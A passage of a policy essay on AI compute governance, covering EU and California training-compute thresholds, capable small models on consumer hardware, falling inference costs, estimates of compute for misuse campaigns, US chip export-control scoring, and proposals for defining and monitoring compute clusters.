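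California counts the original training run and later modifications toward a model's total, but its duties apply to "frontier developers". The definition appears to require that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. On this reading, a company that uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would have a frontier model but would not be a frontier developer.

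## Capable small models that thresholds do not reach

In the European Commission's worked examples, a language model with 600 million parameters exceeds the 10^23 compute threshold and counts as general-purpose, while one with 3.8 billion does not, because the smaller model was trained on about eleven times as much text. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model takes up 0.3 GB and the larger one 1.9 GB, so both fit on a phone. By the bandwidth rule, a phone that reads 60 GB per second could run the smaller model at up to 200 tokens per second and the larger one at up to 32.

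### Size and training compute

The smaller model in the Commission's examples had 60,000 training tokens per parameter, and the larger one about 870. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a fixed amount of training compute produces the strongest model at about 20 tokens per parameter.

That calculation leaves out the cost of running the model after training. A developer who expects millions of users can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 in open-weight models, which anyone can download. By August 2025, recent models used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

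The table shows how much text a dense model of each size needs to reach the two EU lines, at six operations per parameter per token:

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Tokens to reach 10^23 | Tokens to reach 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 0.3 GB | 28 trillion | 2,800 trillion |
| 4 billion | 2 GB | 4.2 trillion | 417 trillion |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 2.1 trillion | 208 trillion |
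| 30 billion | 15 GB | 0.56 trillion | 56 trillion |
| 400 billion | 200 GB | 0.04 trillion | 4.2 trillion |

The device a model fits on is therefore a very poor guide to whether its training compute passes 10^23 operations, but a better one for 10^25, the systemic-risk threshold. Training a 30-billion-parameter model takes only 6.5 × 10^24 operations even with 36 trillion tokens, the number used for the smaller of the Commission's two models. So a model that fits on a gaming card is very likely to be below the systemic-risk threshold, though a long enough stage of reinforcement learning could change this. A model too large for a gaming card can be below it too. Covenant-72B, from the section on scattered training, takes up 36 GB at 4 bits, too much for an RTX 5090, and its training took about a twentieth of the threshold.

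Almost every model that people can run at home is free of the EU's systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates it individually. How much this matters depends on what these models can do.

### How soon frontier ability reaches consumer hardware

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models overall. It found that someone with an RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

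For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, in December 2024. Seven months later, in July 2025, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74 percent. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the lag Epoch AI found was seven months on two of its four measures, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge), six months on an index from Artificial Analysis, and 12 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

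Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The 12-month lag on LMArena fits this warning, because it is harder to prepare a model for whatever people happen to ask. Epoch AI's data also contain some striking differences between tests:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
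| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | Not disclosed | – | 49% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | January 2025 | 33 billion | 16.5 GB | 62% | 74% |
| EXAONE Deep 7.8B (LG) | March 2025 | 7.8 billion | 3.9 GB | 63% | Not listed |
| Hunyuan 4B (Tencent) | August 2025 | 4.2 billion | 2.1 GB | 61% | 52% |

The model size needed to score about 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, fell eightfold in a little over six months, from what fits in a gaming card's memory to what fits in a phone's. The phone-sized model scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond but 22 points lower on MMLU-Pro, so its GPQA Diamond score alone does not show that it could replace GPT-4o.

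Epoch AI lists no newer measurement for consumer hardware among its work on open models. Its 2026 figures cover open-weight models of any size, many of which need a server. Since January 2026, the best of these models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to match scores that frontier models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

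If the lag for a gaming card is still 6 to 12 months, such a card can now run models about as good as the best of December 2025 to June 2026. That is an extrapolation from the 2025 result, but scattered reports from 2026 also point to fast progress on small machines. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that fits on Apple's most expensive laptop. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 10 to 47. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 on the index does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. Because the laptop's memory stayed at 128 GB throughout, most of the gain must have come from better models and compression.

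The lag seems to be longer for phones. *Pocket Power* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o's release. In another post, Tunguz reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored one point higher on Artificial Analysis's index than GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 753 billion parameters. Tunguz is an investor, and these comparisons are weaker evidence than Epoch AI's. Still, the proposed explanation is plausible. A small model has memorised less, so it has to reason its way to more of its answers, which takes more tokens.

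### The falling cost of a fixed score

People without a suitable machine can pay a company to run a model for them, and this is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. It fell 16- to 19-fold per year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in game-based puzzles.

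In Roodman and Bye's main example, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months. They find that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold per year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop comes from lower profit margins rather than savings in compute.

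Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold per year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

These results can be reconciled because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to do something AI could already do, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market, including buyers who move to newer models that work longer on each task. Someone who wants to repeat a fixed task, such as writing convincing fraudulent emails, benefits from the faster price decline.

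Zhu also repeated the analysis without benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of price decline changed by two-thirds. The speed of progress is therefore much less certain than the ranking, and the same is probably true of estimates of lag and model size.

### Puri's measurement of model size

Puri, of the American research organisation RAND, used benchmark data to argue that rules based on compute miss a growing class of threats. The data cover more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Each model's score is its average on six tests of instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics and expert knowledge.

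For each date, Puri took all the models that had passed a given score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. For a score of 35 percent, this size fell about tenfold in a year. Puri found similar trends when analysing each test separately. Meta's Llama models also improved at every size, and the small ones came close to the large ones, at around 45 percent.

Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the tests, which would make the scores higher than the models' abilities justify. The results are also uncertain because they depend on which models people upload. If hundreds of users upload slightly altered copies of one popular small model, the typical size falls even though nobody has built anything new.

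The leaderboard data are also old. The paper is dated January 2026, but its online references were accessed in May 2025 and the best model on the leaderboard scored only 52 percent, so the year in which model sizes fell tenfold probably ended in spring 2025. The tenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to the current rate of progress. The age of the data is not evidence that small models are harmless, because newer ones are considerably better.

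High benchmark scores do not guarantee usefulness either. DeepSeek's R1 scored near the frontier on many benchmarks, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", which is surely an exaggeration. They think the open models of mid-2026, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do much of the coding work that people pay closed models to do. Those models are very large, and small ones may take longer to become as useful as their scores suggest.

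### The compute that harmful campaigns need

Puri also estimated the compute needed for four kinds of harmful campaign: fraudulent emails to a company's staff, political disinformation, phone fraud with cloned voices, and fake sexual images for extortion. Puri based the scale of each campaign on documented cases and broke each one down into pieces of text, images and sound. Puri then measured the operations and memory traffic needed to generate each piece on a V100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA released in 2017.

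Thousands of simulations then gave a range for each campaign, varying text length, available time and the size of the language model (2 to 30 billion parameters). Puri raised the upper limits tenfold to allow for extra work, such as background research or long chains of reasoning, and lowered the lower limits tenfold to allow for more efficient software.

Most of the estimated ranges were within the limits of a single V100 or of the M2 Ultra, a chip in Apple's desktop computers. Ten V100s exceeded the top of every range, and Puri found that a second-hand cluster of that size would cost a few thousand dollars. US export controls covered neither chip.

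The bandwidth rule supports this conclusion. Before the tenfold margin, the largest text campaign in Puri's ranges needs 12.5 million tokens in 15 days, or about 10 tokens per second. With a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the Snapdragon laptop from the earlier tables can generate at most 15 tokens per second, and an RTX 5090 about 119. Cloned-voice calls need less text but a faster response, since the software has to understand the victim and answer within a second or two.

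The simulation assumes that models of this size are good enough to deceive people. Puri admits that nobody has fully proved this, but cites several experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. In other studies, people recognised fake faces and fake voices from small models only about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. In a real case from 2019, an app used a lightweight image model to make fake nude images, and copies of it are still in use.

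Puri's evidence on fraudulent emails is weaker. It relies on an experiment in which emails written by Claude 3.5 deceived people as well as emails by human experts did. Puri points out that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a general ranking of chatbots, but the ranking does not measure how well they deceive people.

The study does not measure how much harm AI would add. The email fraud it examines dates from 2015 and the disinformation campaign from 2017, before language models could do this work. The simulated fraud also assumes that the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts, which may be the hardest part. Since compute did not limit these campaigns, a limit on compute probably would not have stopped them.

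### Why lower limits would affect ordinary users first

Puri's estimates suggest that limits low enough to cover such campaigns would also cover ordinary uses of AI. Puri estimated the compute for five ordinary uses and concluded that each needs more than any of the campaigns. The table gives these estimates in operations. The last row applies the rule of two operations per parameter per token to Puri's ranges for the two text campaigns.

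| Work | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| Transcribing one day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening one day of email for fraud in an organisation of 1,000 people | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a recommendation system for advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 |
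| Harmful text campaigns | 10^15 to 8 × 10^17 |

On these figures, Puri's conclusion is too strong. The call centre and the email filter need less compute than the smallest text campaign, and only the recommendation system clearly needs more than the largest. The estimate for the email filter is also too low, because a thousand employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each make 10 million tokens, not the 800,000 Puri used. With the correct number, the filter needs about 10^16 operations, which is within the range for the campaigns.

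The argument still holds in a weaker form, because the ranges overlap and no limit could separate harmful uses from ordinary ones. Ordinary work also continues day after day, so over 250 working days the email filter would perform 2.5 × 10^18 operations, three times as many as the largest text campaign. A limit on total use would therefore affect the company filtering out fraudulent emails before it affected the person sending them.

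All of these figures are for running models, so they are relevant to rules about access to chips or cloud services, but not directly to the EU's threshold, which counts training compute. Lowering that threshold would affect developers, but someone who downloads a finished model trains nothing and would owe no duties however low it was set.

If an H100 costs $2 per hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and one of 10^23 costs about $140,000. If the EU lowered its systemic-risk threshold to 10^23, universities and small companies would have to carry out the evaluations and incident reporting that now apply to the largest developers. The lower threshold would cover the 600-million-parameter model from the Commission's examples but not the 3.8-billion-parameter model. It also could not remove small models that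 people have already downloaded.

A limit on hardware would have a similar problem. Five RTX 5090s can read memory about as fast as ten V100s, so any limit strict enough to cover Puri's cluster would also cover a handful of gaming computers.

### What defenders of thresholds reply

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. Heim and Koessler treat a threshold as a first filter for finding the most capable new models early, when only a few developers have them. They do not expect it to stop every misuse of AI.

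This reply assumes that dangerous abilities appear first in models trained with a great deal of compute. The lags above suggest that this is usually true, and one reason is that capable small models are often distilled from much larger ones. A regulator that requires tests of the large model therefore learns about a new ability some months before it reaches ordinary computers. The UK's AI Security Institute makes the same point about open-weight models in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Once developers release such a model, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it, so the institute values the gap as advance notice.

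Whether 6 to 12 months' notice is enough depends on the threat. A software company can fix a known flaw in that time, and a bank can change how it confirms payments. Training the public to distrust a familiar voice on the phone would probably take longer, and so would passing a law. The notice is also of little use if the developer keeps its large model private and sells only a distilled version, because the small model may then be the first one outsiders can test.

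Puri accepts that limits on compute still help against harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones. But harm does not always depend on scale. The simulated disinformation campaign involved fewer than 100,000 posts, and Puri notes that researchers think the original campaign influenced a major political event. The remaining disagreement is about emphasis, with Heim and Koessler seeing thresholds as one tool among several, while Puri worries that governments have built most of their policy around compute and have little in place for small models.

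### Abilities that still need large models

All four of Puri's campaigns involve generating large amounts of convincing content, which small models do well. Puri also suggests that designing a dangerous pathogen might take very little compute, but did not simulate this and notes that an attacker would still need a laboratory. The simulation is therefore not evidence that a laptop model can do everything a frontier model can.

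Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in attacking computer systems. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the four-month lag in general ability. In July 2026, AISI put the gap in offensive cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

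These figures are for the largest open models. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, would need about 377 GB at 4 bits per parameter, nearly twelve times the memory of an RTX 5090, and GLM-5.3 is probably a similar size. The lag is likely to be longer for a model that fits on a gaming card, but none of these groups has published a figure for that lag.

Difficult attacks also take a lot of inference. Browser developers publish security fixes some time before users receive them. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If a million tokens cost $2 on average, $1,000 buys 500 million tokens, 40 times as many as the largest text campaign in Puri's ranges uses. An RTX 5090 running a 30-billion-parameter model at the ceiling of about 119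 tokens per second would need about seven weeks to generate that many, and a model of that size might still fail.

Extra inference can partly make up for a smaller model, as Pistillo and Villalobos argue, but slow hardware limits how much is practical. Using a thousand times the normal inference turns a 500-token answer into 500,000 tokens. With a 9-billion-parameter model, that would take at least 21 minutes on an RTX 5090 and over ten hours on a phone. Generating many attempts in parallel would shorten the wait, particularly on the RTX 5090, which has more spare arithmetic capacity.

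Both obstacles are likely to shrink. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, an attack that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year. People who don't own the hardware can also rent it. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, enough for a model the size of GLM-5.2, and would cost $16 an hour at $2 per GPU-hour.

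## Rules that define chips and clusters

A company needs a government licence to ship a server with eight H100s from the United States to China. The regulation identifies chips by their performance instead of by name, and the US government has tightened it several times after chipmakers released products just below its limits. Other rules and proposals apply to clusters, which are groups of linked chips. To apply them, a regulator has to add up the capacity of chips that may come from different makers and use different number formats.

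### How the export-control score works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, maintains the list of goods that need an export licence. Advanced chips come under an entry called 3A090. Its present scoring system dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which defines total processing performance (TPP) as:

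$$\text{TPP}=2\times\text{MacTOPS}\times\text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the maker's data sheet. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and 1,980 × 8 gives the same score.

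When a chip's score varies by number format, the highest score counts. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU scores 64,000 with 16-bit numbers but 140,000 with 8-bit ones, so its official score is at least 140,000. If the two numbers in a multiplication have different bit lengths, the longer one counts, so multiplying 4-bit parameters by 16-bit activations is scored as a 16-bit operation.

The score leaves out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 gaming card at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes that half the numbers in one of the two grids being multiplied are zero. Without that assumption, the speed is 1,676 trillion operations per second and the score is about 6,700.

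Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. The rules use this measure because buyers can combine small chips. A chip a quarter the size of an H100 would score only 3,960, but its density would still be 19.4, and four of them could do as much arithmetic as one H100.

Entry 3A090 covers a data-centre chip if it meets any of these four tests:

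| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The EU's rule for models, by contrast, counts operations equally in every format. A developer who switches an H100 from 16 to 8 bits can reach the EU threshold in half the time, while the chip's export score stays the same. The difference makes some sense because an export score has to cover every format a buyer might use, while a developer reporting a finished training run knows which formats the run used.

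### How the limits changed

The first version of the entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied only to chips that met two thresholds. Speed multiplied by bit length had to be at least 4,800, and the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. NVIDIA's A100 just met both, at 4,992 and exactly 600 GB per second. In China, NVIDIA then sold the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 GB per second.

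In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test and added performance density. A public commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculations.

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, scores 2,368, just under the 2,400 line, and has a density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 line. Its score is less than a sixth of the H100's, but it reads memory faster, at 4,000 GB per second compared with 3,350. By the bandwidth rule, the H20 can generate up to 57 tokens per second for a single user of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, compared with 48 for the H100.

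TPP does not include memory, so the government has regulated memory separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory itself to entry 3A090. According to NVIDIA's disclosure to investors, the government told the company in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then added a memory limit to the regulation, but only to determine which licence applications get a more favourable review.

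### Limits and countries in December 2026

The bureau normally refuses licences for exports to China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered there. Since January 2026 it has considered some exports to China and Macau case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB per second. DRAM is memory in separate chips, including high-bandwidth memory. The limits are just above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which the rule lists as an example along with NVIDIA's H200.

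Sales to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers, and they may not delay US orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment and confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. This check is useful because a TPP score is otherwise based on the peak speed the maker claims.

The table applies the two limits to chips from earlier sections. The scores are calculated from the makers' speeds, without any gain from skipping zeros.

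| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPU of a Galaxy S24 Ultra phone | 360 | Shared with the rest of the phone | Below entry 3A090 |
| NPU of a Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme laptop | 640 | 228 GB/s | Below entry 3A090 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Below entry 3A090, but subject to the 2025 licence demand |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 1,792 GB/s | Within both limits |
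| Groq 3 LPU | 9,600 | SRAM does not count | Within both limits |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Within both limits |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,200 | 4,900 GB/s | Within both limits |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Within both limits |
| NVIDIA Rubin | At least 140,000 | 19,200 GB/s | Over both limits |

The Groq chip meets the bandwidth limit because the limit counts only DRAM, even though the chip reads its on-chip SRAM at 150,000 GB per second, 23 times the limit. It might fail another condition, because the rule's summary restricts the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States in January 2026.

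A further rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", in line with a presidential order, and makes three main changes to who needs a licence:

- Exporters need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
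- Exporters need one for chips going to any data centre, wherever it is, that will give companies from China or the other embargoed countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.
- Data centres that already provided such access need one within 90 days, which means by February 17, 2027.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for two groups of countries that the US government watches for national-security or missile-technology reasons. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing but which the government never enforced. The public can comment on the new interim rule until January 19, 2027.

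### Gaming cards, inference chips and phone processors

Entry 3A090 exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, unless they score 4,800 or more. Most gaming cards are therefore exempt, but the RTX 5090 is not. NVIDIA made a version for China, the RTX 5090 D, whose advertised speed gives a score of 4,750. In 2023, the bureau created a procedure that can let exporters notify it of a shipment of gaming chips above the threshold instead of applying for a licence.

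This exemption depends partly on how a company describes its product. A chip with a score of 4,000 and a density of 6 needs a licence if the maker sells it for servers, but not if the maker sells it only for gaming.

The entry does not distinguish between training and inference. The Groq 3 LPU cannot train large models, but its score of 9,600 puts it in the upper tier. The H20 falls below the lower tier, although it is better at inference than its score suggests.

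Phone processors score far too low for entry 3A090, but a separate rule can still affect them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) treats certain advanced chips as upper-tier data-centre chips until someone shows otherwise. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that this presumption applies when a chip factory or packaging company exports logic chips made with "16/14 nanometer" or finer technology. That includes every recent flagship phone processor.

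The 2025 rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption. One is for the chip's designer to have approved or authorised status. The other two require a trusted factory or packager to confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A factory can estimate this number from the chip's area without knowing how fast the chip will run. Apple's A17 Pro phone chip has 19 billion. The November 2026 rule narrows these options for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips.

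The entry is harder to apply to experimental chips. It covers chips with "digital processing units", which describes IBM's NorthPole but not an array that computes with currents. At 400 megahertz, NorthPole performs about 420 trillion 4-bit operations per second and scores 1,680. Its area of about 800 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.1, so the entry does not cover it. IBM's analogue chip from 2023 would score about 500 if a regulator counted its equivalent operations as 8-bit. Real analogue chips also contain digital circuits, so the wording probably matters less than the low scores.

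### Defining a cluster

US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 100 Gbit/s (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The order didn't specify a number format for the 10^20 figure, so it was unclear how many chips it took to reach the limit. It would take about 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers but about 50,000 with 8-bit numbers. With Rubin GPUs, it would take 25,000 at 16 bits but about 2,900 at 4 bits.

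The November 2026 rule avoids this ambiguity by adding up TPP. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for remote access as 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 760 H100s, 600 Trainium3 chips or 1,250 Groq LPUs. Reaching it would take at most 86 Rubin GPUs, slightly more than the 72 in a single rack. Unlike the 2023 order, the rule also adds together the TPP of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work as a single system.

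The AI Diffusion Rule would also have set national limits in total processing performance (TPP). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, some foreign companies could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 advanced GPUs through 2027, or about 5 billion TPP if each counted as an H100.

International proposals to restrict AI development set much lower limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. The four that give numbers are all from 2025 and are by Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre, and Al Ramiah and colleagues. An H100 runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so 16 H100s run at about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

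| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing of clusters above | Ban on clusters above | Monitoring or licensing of training above | Ban on training above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | – | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
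| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | – | – | 10^25 FLOP |

Clusters at the proposed size limits would take very different lengths of time to reach the training limits. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach Scher and colleagues' monitoring limit for training and five years to reach their ban. A cluster at Miotti and colleagues' licensing limit would need almost eight years to perform 10^25 operations, so regulators would know about it long before it could complete a training run that needs a licence. A cluster at Aguirre's limit would take less than ten months to reach his training limit.

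Low limits are harder to enforce because small facilities are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In the study they rely on, software searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning, and 16 fit in two servers.

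Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on one study. The figure also corresponds to more computing power with newer chips. About 1,130 Rubin GPUs match the 8-bit speed of 10,000 H100s, and the Rubin GPUs alone would draw only 2 megawatts. Inspectors who look for large power connections should therefore state their detection limit in megawatts instead of H100s.

To enforce a limit as low as 16 H100s, regulators would have to track chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work for new chips, because one company makes nearly all advanced AI chips and only three make high-bandwidth memory. For existing chips, they cite Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably belong to known companies too, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million are unaccounted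 for.

### What an H100-equivalent means for another chip

A limit of 16 H100s is clear if the cluster contains H100s. For any other chip, someone has to choose a measure for the conversion. Amazon's Trainium3 runs at 2.52 quadrillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, but Amazon's technical documentation lists only 671 trillion with 16-bit numbers. The table shows how many H100s one chip stands for under each measure, and how many a cluster of 20 does:

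| Measure | Trainium3 | H100 | H100-equivalents, one chip | H100-equivalents, 20 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed with 16-bit numbers (FLOP/s) | 6.7 × 10^14 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 0.68 | 14 |
| Speed with 8-bit numbers (FLOP/s) | 2.52 × 10^15 | 1.98 × 10^15 | 1.27 | 25 |
| TPP | 20,200 | 15,800 | 1.27 | 25 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 1.46 | 29 |
| Memory capacity | 144 GB | 80 GB | 1.8 | 36 |

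The 20 chips are under a 16-H100 limit when measured by 16-bit speed, but well over it by every other measure. If the regulator changed the measure, the owner could exceed the limit without adding a chip.

The gap is much larger for a chip with an unusual design. A Groq 3 LPU equals 0.6 H100s by 8-bit speed, 45 by memory bandwidth if on-chip memory counts, and less than 0.01 by memory capacity.

TPP is probably the safest of these measures for a rule about training. It is already in law, it needs only published figures, and it does not depend on which format the owner reports using. A rule based on TPP would still misclassify the LPU, so a regulator could set a minimum memory capacity for a chip to count as a training chip. A rule about serving models to users would also need to include memory bandwidth.

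International negotiators would have to settle details such as which chips count. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think they could. They believe the October 2023 export rule covered the right chips, because buyers in China went from legally buying near-equivalents of the restricted chips to smuggling. The H20 is evidence against this, because it was legal under that rule and China bought it in large numbers. Aarne and Petrie do expect countries to keep renegotiating the definitions as chips change.

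### Checks that could work across many chips

A cluster limit also needs a way to check where chips are and what they do. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for this on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative. The table gives the ratings for eight of them. The last column is inferred from what each mechanism needs.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Ansari's rating | Could it cover chips already sold? |
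| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' records | Chip types and hours rented | Deployable now | Yes, if a cloud company runs them |
| Power monitoring | Electricity data for the site | Deployable now, for rough detection | Yes, in large sites |
| Inspections | Access to the building | Deployable now | Yes, once someone knows where they are |
| Chip registry | A unique identity for each chip | Near-term | Yes, after a census |
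| Location checks | A secret key on the chip and a network of servers | Near-term in software | Only chips with suitable security hardware |
| Operation counting on the chip | Secure counters and a shared unit | Needs research and development | Partly, through existing counters |
| Built-in off-switches | New circuits and a licensing authority | Needs research and development | No |
| Built-in limits on links between chips | New chip designs | Speculative | No |

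The mechanisms that are ready now do not depend on the chip's design. A cloud company's rental records cover TPUs as well as GPUs, and a regulator can work out the maximum number of operations from a list of chip speeds. An electricity meter also works for any chip, but a regulator cannot use it to distinguish AI training from weather simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise false alarms.

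Software that recognises training by its pattern of activity is less portable across chips. Ansari reports that such software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The data came from one research cluster, so developers would probably have to retrain the software for TPUs or wafer-sized chips, which use power and memory differently.

#### Location checks

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

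The method requires very little of the chip, and the H100 already has security hardware that could do it. Other chipmakers would have to build in a comparable key and let outsiders verify its signatures. A software update might add the check to chips that already have such hardware, but a trustworthy key has to be built in at the factory. Microcontrollers and older accelerators often lack one, and a device with no network connection cannot reply.

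#### Counting operations on the chip

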